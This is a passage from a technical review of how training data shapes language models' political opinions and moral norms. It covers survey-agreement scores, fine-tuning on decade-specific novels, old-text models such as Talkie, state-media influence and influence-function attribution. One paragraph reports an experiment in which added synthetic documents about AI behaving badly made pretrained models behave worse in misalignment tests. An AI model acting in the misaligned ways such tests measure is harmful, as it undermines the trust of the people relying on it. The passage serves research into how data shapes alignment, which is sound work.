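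A correlation can't detect this narrowing. If a corpus supports four policies at rates of 60%, 55%, 45% and 40%, and a model supports them at 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%, the correlation is a perfect 1. An auditor who wants to predict how often a model will endorse a norm also needs a measure of distance. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced one for comparing models with survey respondents:

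agreement = 1 − WD/(N − 1)

N is the number of answer options, and WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and by how many options, to match the other. If everyone in a survey chooses the first of four options and the model always chooses the second, the agreement is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model always chooses the fourth, the agreement is 0.

Santurkar and colleagues applied this score to 1,498 survey questions and found that models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One OpenAI model expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. These models are long obsolete, but the result is an early example of model opinions both shifting and narrowing.

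Two more recent models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed most with the newest of three successive waves of the World Values Survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared them with each wave using the same score, on 75 questions asked in all three. The comparison covered only countries that the models already matched fairly well. If the researchers chose those countries by how well the models matched the newest wave, as seems likely, the choice may have exaggerated the trend.

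Liu and colleagues suggest that the result arises because present-day annotators reward present-day opinions and because the web has more new text than old. If the amount of new text explains the result, an auditor could improve a forecast by dating the passages in a corpus and giving recent ones more weight. Dating them would help much less if the annotators' preferences explain it, because those preferences are not part of the pretraining corpus.

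### From political stance to moral norms

Some of the eight policy issues overlap with moral norms. The issue of liberal society includes gender equality, and law and order is related to respect for authority. But moral norms concern how people should behave, not what governments should do. Someone can believe that divorce is wrong and still oppose a ban on it. The eight issues also don't cover a model's opinion on whether grown sons should obey their fathers.

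A model's general left-right position also doesn't reliably predict its moral views. Santurkar and colleagues found that even generally liberal models expressed conservative views on subjects such as religion.

Researchers can measure a model's moral norms directly. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, compared the probabilities a model gave to opposite endings of a sentence, such as "getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "getting a divorce is never justifiable". They averaged the difference in log probability over five pairs of endings and used this average as the model's score. GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' moral ratings. When the sentences named a country and the scores were compared with World Values Survey answers from 55 countries, the correlation was only 0.41.

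Part of the difference comes from the choice of norms. The English-language ratings included many rules that almost everyone accepts, such as not killing people, and a high correlation is easy to get when some items are obviously right and others obviously wrong. The survey covered more contested subjects, such as divorce. An audit that included both murder and obedience to fathers could also find a high correlation, even if it predicted nothing about the disputed norms.

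GPT-3 also rated wife-beating and political violence in poorer, non-Western countries as more acceptable than people there did. Ramezani and Xu had warned that a model might make this mistake if English-language texts often associate such countries with violence. If so, a corpus with many reports of a practice could lead a model to misjudge whether local people approve of it, which is another reason to label reports separately from endorsements.

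The political results therefore give some reason to expect that norms widely endorsed in a corpus will also appear in a model's answers, but they don't show how strong the relationship will be. Norms are probably harder to predict than policies, because writers argue openly about taxes and migration but often leave norms unstated. A direct test would need about 160 norms to estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within roughly 0.1. It should concentrate on disputed norms, include some that don't divide left from right, and compare each model's answers with other models' corpora as well as its own.

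## Testing by changing what a model is trained on

Studies that correlate a corpus with a model's opinions can't show where the opinions came from, because most web corpora have similar leanings. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the training data, hold everything else constant, and check whether the model's answers change. Underwood, in the study of anachronism, gives an example from literary history. Novels about the independent "New Woman" may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Nobody can rerun the century without those novels, but a researcher could train one model on the period's writing and another on the same writing with the novels removed, then compare the two models' answers about marriage.

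Training also involves chance, since programs usually shuffle the documents. Two models trained on the same data will differ a little, so the researcher needs to train several models on each version of the data to know how large a difference to ignore.

### Adding text or starting from nothing

Fine-tuning is the test that needs the least compute. The researcher trains a finished model briefly on a small set of examples. Continued pretraining uses raw text and next-token prediction, as the original pretraining did, and usually needs more text. Either way, the model keeps most of what it had already learned. Fine-tuning on sermons therefore measures the effect of extra sermons on a model already trained on thousands of them, but not what would have happened if the developer had left every sermon out.

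Training from scratch can answer that question, but it costs more and usually produces a weaker model. Underwood's team paid $29.50 to fine-tune a commercial model on about 200 passages. They also trained GPT-1914 from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914, which would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates. GPT-1914 has only 774 million parameters, and its writing is much less coherent than a modern model's.

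The result is easiest to interpret when the two sets of training texts differ in only one respect. *Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) describes a program that swaps the gendered words in a novel and changes nothing else. In the swapped *Pride and Prejudice*, daughters inherit and Mr. Bennet worries about marrying off his sons. Training one model on original novels and another on swapped ones would show how much the novels' gender roles affect a model. The test would work best with models trained from scratch, because a model already trained many times on *Pride and Prejudice* might treat the swapped version as an oddity.

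### Novels from seven decades

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, from the 1950s to the 2010s. They trained a separate copy of each model on each decade's 64 to 97 books. Each copy then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and GPT-4 recorded the gender of the person described.

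Llama 3 70B made the chief executive a woman in 8% of its answers after training on novels from the 1950s, and in 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. The table also gives results for the other two models, and for a sentence about who cleans the house while the speaker is at work.

| Decade of novels | Woman as chief executive: Llama | Gemini | Mixtral | Woman as homemaker: Llama | Gemini | Mixtral |
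|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 20% | 14% | 50% | 34% | 32% |
| 1960s | 4% | 28% | 20% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| 1970s | 8% | 24% | 12% | 34% | 24% | 30% |
| 1980s | 4% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| 1990s | 12% | 30% | 28% | 32% | 30% | 12% |
| 2000s | 12% | 32% | 16% | 28% | 20% | 22% |
| 2010s | 22% | 22% | 30% | 18% | 16% | 28% |

Madhusudan and colleagues describe their trends as consistent across the three models, but the table only partly supports this. Gemini's share of women chief executives ended almost where it began, and Mixtral's fluctuated. Llama's rose from 4 answers in 50 to 11, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. Some other trends ran in opposite directions in different models. The share of answers that made a brilliant mathematician Black fell from 28% to 6% in Llama but rose from 20% to 34% in Gemini.

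The fall in women homemakers is more convincing, at least in Llama, where they went from 25 answers to 9. Men didn't replace them, accounting for 8% of Llama's answers in both the first decade and the last. Answers in which GPT-4 found no gendered person made up the difference.

The fine-tuning clearly had some effect. After training on the 1950s novels, about 23% of the names of people, places and organisations in Llama's answers also occurred in those novels, compared with 0.4% before. Gemini learned names about equally well from books in a well-known training collection and from books outside it, so the method doesn't seem to depend on whether a model was already trained on the books. After fine-tuning, the three models also gave similar answers to some questions, such as making a nurse a woman 69% to 73% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the biases come mainly from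 the books, although models that were all trained on web text about nurses might agree on this anyway.

It is harder to show that the novels' content caused the differences between decades. The term "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, so Llama can't have learned from them who holds that job. It may have generalised from the bosses and secretaries who do appear. But the prose may also have cued Llama to use what it had already learned about the 1950s, much of it from modern writers. Fine-tuning another copy on recent novels set in the 1950s would help separate these explanations.

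The design also has only one copy of each model per decade, so nobody knows how much two copies trained on the same decade would differ. Splitting each decade's novels into random halves and training a copy on each half would measure the difference. Like the other measures of gender roles, these answers show associations rather than norms.

*When More Data Is Not Enough* describes a related experiment that continued the pretraining of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on texts from each decade between the 1910s and the 2010s. The resulting versions were compared with surveys of attitudes to gender and with the share of women in various occupations. The version that best matched a survey was not necessarily the one from the survey's own decade. The match with a 1950s survey also did not improve steadily as the training text grew to include every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Changes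 in the models seemed to lag behind major historical events.

The comparison with occupations gave nearly the same pattern across models whether the employment figures came from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s. The study presents this as evidence that language preserves long-lasting social structures. A simpler explanation is that most nurses were women and most carpenters were men in all three decades, so a model that ranks jobs well for one decade will rank them well for the others. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that adding text from the 1950s will give a model that decade's attitudes.

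### Same topics, different wording

Novels from different decades differ in many ways, so even a clear result wouldn't show which property of the text mattered. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) varied one property at a time. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, on 100 topics such as fishing, slaughterhouses and pets. The two passages in a pair share a topic and differ in one of ten features. For example, one passage says there is a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, because neglecting them is cruel. Its partner says there is a protocol for freeing them, because they cause obstruction and contamination.

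For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They did this with five random seeds for each of two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 200 fine-tunes.

To test the results, they wrote 50 questions, each with two possible endings. One ending favours the animals, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for instance that the costs are too high. A model's score on a question is

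(1/n) log P(ending that favours the animals) − (1/m) log P(other ending)

where n and m are the lengths of the endings in tokens. A positive score means that the model finds the ending that favours the animals more probable per token. The endings share almost all their words about animal welfare, so a model can't score well merely by recognising the subject.

In an earlier attempt, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted questions about animal welfare, and moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. These effects almost disappeared when they rewrote the pairs so that both passages contained similar animal-welfare words, because the models had learned the vocabulary but not the stance.

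The table gives the average score after training on passages with a feature, minus the average score after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
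| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete description | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The five largest effects in Llama were all smaller in Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn suspect that 100 passages are barely enough to shift a model of that size.

A positive number in the table can mean that one kind of passage lowered a model's preference for animals less than the other kind did. Before any fine-tuning, both models already preferred the ending that favours the animals on 48 of the 50 questions, with average scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Training Llama on passages that expressed certainty lowered its score to 0.688, and training it on tentative ones lowered it further, to 0.496. Passages with moral vocabulary did raise the score, to 0.891.

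Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position when the text states one, but learns only about the scene when the text just describes it. This explanation fits moral vocabulary well, but it fits certainty and hedging less well, because a passage can express certainty or doubt about plain facts. In one pair of passages, sensors either confirm or only suggest that an animal is in the shaft, and neither passage includes a position on how to treat it. The researchers also acknowledge that the endings that don't favour the animals contain more concessions. Training on hedged text may simply make a model more likely to produce concessive sentences, whatever the subject. Fine-tuning on hedged passages about an unrelated subject, such as plumbing, would test this.

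The five runs also used the same hundred passages. They show that the effects hold across random seeds, but different passages might give different results. The evidence for moral vocabulary in Mistral is weak even apart from this limitation (p = 0.049, with ten features tested).

Even with these doubts, the experiment suggests that auditing a corpus by counting topics can miss differences that affect a model. The two sets of passages for each feature cover the same 100 topics, so their topic counts would match. Yet Llama's score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 0.9 depending on which set it was trained on. Similarly, a corpus with 1,000 reports that people in some valley expect sons to obey their fathers may affect a model quite differently from one with 1,000 sermons telling sons to obey. A codebook that separates reporting from prescribing would record this difference. A field for hedging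 would also be useful, so that "a grown son should perhaps listen to his father" isn't counted the same as a flat command.

Auditors also can't rely on their own sense of which passages are persuasive. Brazilek and Dunn cite research in which people changed their attitudes more after becoming absorbed in a concrete story than after reading a direct argument. In Brazilek and Dunn's own experiment, narrative structure helped but concrete sensory detail hurt.

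These experiments were very small. Each training set had 100 passages of about 140 characters, and the models were trained on them after pretraining. It is unknown whether the same features matter in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers wouldn't need to train a model from scratch to study the norms of the past if fine-tuning could fully replace a model's modern assumptions. Underwood's team tested whether it could, using books from 1905 to 1914. Prompting was the least effective method. When the team gave GPT-4o passages from the period and asked it to continue in the same style, a program that estimates when a text was written placed most of the results in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages, the smaller GPT-4o mini produced text that the program dated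 much as it dated real writing from the period.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, then part of Germany, and the disease beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus. Expert readers saw four answers to a question, one real and three from models, and had to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, and an answer from one of the two models without fine-tuning 14%.

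The readers had difficulty judging attitudes. In an earlier version of the test, experts looked at one answer at a time and agreed only moderately on whether it was plausible for 1914 (kappa 0.55). One problem was deciding how ethnocentric a writer of the time should sound. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's style more completely than its assumptions, which is another reason for caution about the models trained on novels by decade.

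Several groups have since trained larger models on old text alone. Talkie, which Nick Levine and colleagues released in 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with GPT-5.5's. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Each model completed every sentence 25 times, and the researchers used the most frequent verdict.

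The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve subjects, which included contraception, premarital sex, euthanasia and women in high political office. Talkie, for example, answered that the death penalty for murder and spanking a misbehaving child are both justifiable. This is direct evidence that a model trained on different text can express different norms.

The comparison doesn't show that the training text caused all ten differences, because GPT-5.5 is also much larger than Talkie and has had far more post-training. GPT-5.5 initially declined to take a side in 94 of 300 answers, so the researchers forced it to choose one. They also selected contested subjects, some of them because public opinion had changed a lot.

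It is also unclear whether Talkie expresses the norms of its own period. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority in the earliest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would match the majority on five or more questions over a third of the time. However, the polls date from 1936 or later, so public opinion may have changed since Talkie's period. The corpus also over-represents people who could write and whose work libraries kept.

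Yakura and colleagues had 240 people each talk to one of the two models. Those who talked to Talkie often noticed that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. An auditor who counted only general statements about equality in old books could wrongly conclude that the books treated particular groups as equals.

A better comparison is between Talkie and a model with the same design and training budget that was trained on the modern web. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. In one test, a model must give the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

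| Model | Filling gaps in period text | Choosing passages that fit a given writer or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, trained on text from before 1930 | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Talkie's twin, trained on the web | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% |

Talkie and its twin differ mainly in their data, so the data probably explains most of the difference in their results. Fine-tuning brought Qwen close to Talkie at filling gaps but helped much less with passages that depend on a writer's outlook. These questions range from grammar to religion, so the scores don't measure norms separately. A simple next step would be to ask both versions of Talkie the twelve moral questions.

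The ranking changes when models write their own answers. On a scale where authentic passages average 90, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 at writing passages to fit a given context, and the version of Talkie tuned for conversation scored 32.9. But commercial models tend to exaggerate how the past differed from the present, for instance by making female characters too pious, so an auditor who asked one what Victorians believed could get a caricature.

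Underwood and colleagues propose an experiment close to a norm audit. A researcher would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to it for different decades, countries and genres. Fiction might show, for example, that readers had already accepted behaviour that the conduct books condemned. None of the models they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

Training only on old text also requires keeping modern text out at every stage. Talkie's developers avoided the newest software for reading scanned pages because it can insert modern facts. Post-training can introduce modern text too, since its example conversations usually come from the present. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) limited the responses in its instruction tuning to vocabulary from historical documents. This excludes modern words, but the responses can still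 express modern attitudes.

### State media and writing about AI

Governments have changed language models' training data for years, usually unintentionally, by controlling what newspapers and websites publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, combined an experiment with several observational studies to measure the effect. They found text coordinated by the Chinese state in open training corpora. They then continued pretraining an open-weight model on such text, and its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive.

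The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked these models the same questions in Chinese and English. The answers about China's institutions and leaders were more positive in Chinese. One would expect this if state media makes up more of the Chinese training text than of the English, but Chinese and English writing also differ in many other ways. The experiment with the open-weight model makes the state media explanation more plausible, although it can't show how much of the difference between languages comes from state media.

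These audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since tested newer models and found that they complete distinctive phrases from state media considerably more often. This shows that models are still being trained on the text, though memorising a phrase doesn't mean that a model's answers will agree with it.

How much it matters for people who use chatbots is less certain. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. But a chatbot that rejects a false story can still describe a government more warmly in one language than in another. State media can also influence answers without any training, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. *The World as Viewed by 136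 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports that retrieving such articles can widen the differences between a system's answers in different languages.

Some developers already filter their data for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why its developers took special care with Russian text. Russian law suppresses public disagreement with the state on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages on those subjects tend to present a single view. These pages would mislead an auditor who treated them as a survey of Russian opinion. But an auditor trying to predict a model's behavior would still need to count them, whether or not their writers were sincere.

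In a similar experiment in early 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on corpora that contained different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. The models behaved worse in tests when the corpus included added synthetic documents about AI behaving badly, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them, so pretraining data can still influence the finished assistant.

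## Tracing behaviour back to training documents

Retraining a model without a set of documents is the most direct way to find out what they contributed, but doing this separately for each of a billion documents is impractical. Influence scores estimate the effects of retraining using a single trained model. The researcher chooses a behaviour, such as the probability that the model completes "A grown son should" with "obey his father". Each document's score estimates how that behaviour would change if the document had counted slightly more in training.

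### Tracing bias in a word embedding

Word embeddings are cheap to retrain, so researchers can check such estimates. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked how much each document in a corpus contributes to an embedding's gender bias. They defined a document's contribution as

B(w) − B(w̃)

where w is the embedding trained on the whole corpus, w̃ is the one trained without the document, and B measures bias. B compares science words, such as "algebra", with arts words, such as "poetry". For each word, they took its average cosine similarity with male words minus its average with female words. B is the mean of this difference for science words minus the mean for arts words, divided by the standard deviation over all the words. A positive B means that science words lie closer to men than arts words do.

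The embedding program, GloVe, learns from a table of how often words occur near each other. Brunet and colleagues subtracted a document's counts from the table, estimated how far the vectors of the test words would move, and recalculated B. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words with 75 numbers each, the full calculation would need a matrix with about 15 million rows. They held some of GloVe's parameters fixed, which let them treat each word separately with a matrix of 75 rows.

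They tested the method on Simple English Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. When they removed sets of documents and retrained the embedding, the bias changed almost exactly as predicted, an agreement that *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) calls remarkable. This is strong evidence that the method works for a small model, but an embedding's bias reflects associations between words, not the writers' stances.

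### The influence function

Brunet and colleagues used an influence function, a tool from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to machine learning in 2017. Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on document z, which is higher when the model predicts the document's tokens badly. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n documents. If one document z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises

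R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the new minimum, the gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each weight) is zero:

∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Since ∇R is zero at θ*, its value nearby is approximately H(θ − θ*). H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For small ε, this gives

θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

If f(θ) measures the behaviour, multiplying this movement by the gradient of f gives the change in f. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

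−∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Adding another copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/n, and removing it to ε = −1/n.

Let f be the log probability of "obey his father" in a model with only two weights, with gradient (1, 1). The loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and H⁻¹ has 1/4 and 1.

| Document | Gradient of its loss | Movement of the weights per unit of ε | Influence | Influence without H⁻¹ |
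|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sermon | (−2, −1) | (0.5, 1) | +1.5 | +3 |
| Travel diary | (−4, 2) | (1, −2) | −1 | +2 |

In a corpus of 1,000 documents, removing the sermon would lower the phrase's log probability by 1.5/1,000, making the phrase about 0.15% less likely. Leaving out H⁻¹ gives the travel diary's estimated influence the wrong sign, because the diary's gradient is largest for the first weight, which the rest of the corpus strongly constrains.

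### TrackStar and MAGIC

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. TrackStar, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced, avoids this by compressing the gradients. Matlin and colleagues applied it to OLMo 3 as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of a document's loss for each of the model's main weight matrices.
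2. Multiply each gradient by random matrices that shrink it to 256 numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Adjust the result with a small approximate curvature matrix, estimated from 100,000 training documents and the test questions.
4. Scale it to length 1.
5. Do the same for a test question, take the dot product of the two results, and add up the dot products for all the weight matrices.

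Scaling prevents documents with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but the score then compares only gradient directions and no longer estimates how much removing a document would change an answer. Researchers can store the compressed gradients and score them against new questions later. The original study used models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. It scored every candidate passage without first filtering for passages that shared words with the question.

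*MAGIC* (2025) gives every document a weight of 1, treats the whole training run as a function of these weights, and calculates the exact derivative of the behaviour with respect to each weight, without assuming that training has reached a minimum. This requires the model's state at every training step, which would take too much space to store. The REPLAY algorithm, explained in *GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, solves this by saving occasional checkpoints and re-running the steps between them when needed.

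A tiny example shows how this works. A model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0. Training on a document moves θ halfway towards a target, which is 4 for document A and 2 for document B. If the documents have weights a and b, θ is 2a after A and

2a + b(1 − a)

after B. With both weights at 1, θ ends at 2. The derivative is 2 − b = 1 for A and 1 − a = 0 for B. Removing A would indeed lower θ by 1, and removing B would change nothing, because A has already moved θ to B's target.

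To predict the effect of removing several documents, MAGIC adds up their derivatives. In the example, this predicts that θ would end at 1 without A and B, but θ would actually stay at 0. The approximation works much better in practice, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the method's predictions as nearly perfect. But each behaviour needs its own pass back through the entire training run, which is probably why corpus-scale studies still use approximations such as TrackStar.

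### Social and scientific questions

Matlin and colleagues used TrackStar to find which kinds of text support different abilities in OLMo 3 7B. Their study later appeared as *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). They scored 5.68 million documents, or 10.5 billion tokens, spread as evenly as possible over the 576 WebOrganizer bins. They used four multiple-choice tests:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
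|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA: 10,000 questions about everyday social situations | MMLU Social Sciences: 3,077 questions |
| Science | ARC-Challenge: 1,172 science problems | MMLU STEM: 3,018 questions |

The document gradients came from the base model, but the question gradients came from the post-trained version, which follows the test format more reliably. Combining them requires a simplifying assumption about how post-training affected the curvature.

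Single-document scores were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged them within each bin and expressed each average as the number of standard deviations from the mean of all bins. A positive result therefore means only that a bin supports a test more than the average bin does.

The bins that most influenced SocialIQA differed from those that most influenced the other three tests. Across the 576 bins, scores for SocialIQA correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with scores for the other tests, whose scores correlated at 0.53 to 0.86 with each other. (The study also gives the second range as 0.76 to 0.86, but only the wider range fits its summary statistics.) Technical documentation had the most influence on the other three tests, while customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums stood out for SocialIQA. Creative writing was close to neutral, so the result doesn't simply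 mean that stories teach social reasoning.

The top bin for SocialIQA was labelled as customer support pages about literature, but it contains short questions and answers of the kind a book club might exchange, with an average length of 245 words and about three times the usual rate of "you" and "your". It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, but −1.9 for ARC-Challenge, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences. Discussing why characters behave as they do could well help a model with social questions, but short questions and answers also resemble the format of the test.

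Form doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The bin scored 17.6 for the SocialIQA questions that the model answered correctly and only 4.5 for those it got wrong, though all the questions have the same format.

The bin contains only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion sorted documents. When Matlin and colleagues weighted bins by token count, the largest contributions to SocialIQA came from much bigger bins of technical and tutorial text. A kind of text can therefore have exceptional influence per document but contribute little to the model overall.

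### Moral questions

An appendix to the study applies the same method to further tests, including several about morality. The table shows how well the model did on the moral tests and which bin scored highest for each.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Chance | Top bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and humanities subjects in MMLU | 1,652 | 53.3% | 25% | Literature, customer support |
| MoralExceptQA, on when people may break a rule | 148 | 63.5% | 50% | Social life, documentation |
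| ETHICS, without its justice questions | 17,263 | 56.6% | 50% | Industrial, documentation |
| MORABLES, on the morals of fables | 709 | 26.0% | 20% | Politics, legal notices |
| ETHICS, justice questions only | 2,704 | 42.6% | 50% | Literature, customer support |

Attribution mostly ranks different bins first for different tests, which suggests that the model didn't learn morality from one part of the corpus. Only one bin ranks first for two tests, and these are the test on which the model did best relative to chance and the test it failed. Matlin and colleagues treat the failed test as a control, since attribution can't find the source of an ability that a model doesn't have. The top bin for MoralExceptQA is the smallest of all, and the test has only 148 questions, so that result could easily be noise.

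Some bins appear to help with tests in general. In one comparison, documentation about politics scored above average for all 12 social and moral tests, by 3.5 standard deviations on average. Its average for the control tests was slightly higher, at 3.6.

These tests also have right answers, so their scores measure how well the model finds them. To trace a norm, an auditor would have to choose a behaviour that shows which side the model takes, such as its preference for "should obey his father" over "need not obey his father".

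### Unlearning as a check

Matlin and colleagues checked their scores by making the base model "unlearn" influential documents. This is much cheaper than retraining without them. The training program follows two gradients at once, one from a set of documents to forget and one from a set to retain:

g = g_retain/‖g_retain‖ − g_forget/‖g_forget‖

Each step moves the weights in the direction opposite to g, which lowers the loss on the documents to retain and raises it on those to forget. Dividing by the lengths prevents either set from dominating. The process normally stops when the model predicts the forgotten documents no better than it originally predicted shuffled versions of them.

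For each of the 24 topics, the researchers made the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a given test. In a separate run, it forgot 200 random documents on the same topic. Three repetitions gave 72 pairs of runs per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after forgetting the influential documents.

| Test | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
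|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check clearly supports the scores only for SocialIQA, and the effect there was small compared with the model's original accuracy of 80.3%. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more harm than forgetting the chosen ones. The researchers chose documents by topic, not by bin, so they haven't tested whether the book-club pages matter as much as their score suggests.

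Forgetting the most influential documents from one topic, rather than from all topics, made the damage about twice as specific to SocialIQA but much less specific to MMLU Social Sciences.

Another experiment used questions about hints, faux pas and puzzling social behaviour from ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's minds. Making the model forget documents about social life lowered its accuracy on these questions by 12 or 24 points, depending on the measure, after subtracting the loss in a control run. Attribution would have missed this large effect, because social life ranked only in the middle by influence. Across topics, influence was almost unrelated to how much accuracy fell after forgetting. The researchers did not run this kind of check for the moral tests.

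Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for removing documents before training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that suppressed behaviour can return and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. A failed check might therefore be due to poor unlearning rather than a wrong score.

The provenance study took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor. Calculating document gradients used 20,000 of these, sorting the corpus 8,000 and unlearning 6,000. Adding new questions takes little computation, since the gradients for six tests took only 20 hours and the scoring ran on ordinary processors. But the sample contained less than half a percent of Dolma 3's distinct documents, and calculating gradients for the rest at the same rate would take over 4 million hours. The results come from a single model,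 though the project's website lists repeats on two other open models as in progress.

### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

Influence scores can be a poor guide to which documents to delete. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on 1 billion tokens of web text. They scored each document using the average gradient of many toxic completions, so that the score would reflect toxicity in general. They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

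Toxic completions also contain common words such as "the", so documents full of those words can score highly. Most of a long document may be harmless even if one sentence is vile, so a single score for the whole document can hide that sentence or lead a developer to delete everything around it.

Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones, which cancels much of what the two have in common. They also scored each token separately. This is possible because a document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. They selected up to 2% of all tokens, mostly from documents with many high-scoring tokens, and included the immediate neighbours of each one. They then trained models with the loss

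−Σ log P(other tokens) + λ Σ log P(selected tokens)

with λ = 1. The added term penalises the model for giving the selected tokens a high probability. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, this reduced toxicity four- to tenfold in models of up to 1 billion parameters without much loss of fluency.

The improvement comes partly from the penalty, which trains the model to avoid certain words, whereas deleting a document only stops the model from learning from it. A classifier that needs little compute to recognise toxic words might work as well with the same penalty. Scoring the corpus with a 1-billion-parameter model would have taken 145 hours on one processor, but using the small model with other shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours.

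Subtracting a contrasting gradient should help with norms too. The difference between the gradients of two log probabilities is the gradient of the log of their ratio:

∇log P(x) − ∇log P(y) = ∇log [P(x)/P(y)]

If x is "should obey his father" and y is "need not obey his father", a document that only makes the model more likely to mention fathers and obedience should have little influence on the ratio. The highest scores should then go to documents that favour one completion over the other.

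### Attribution to a concept

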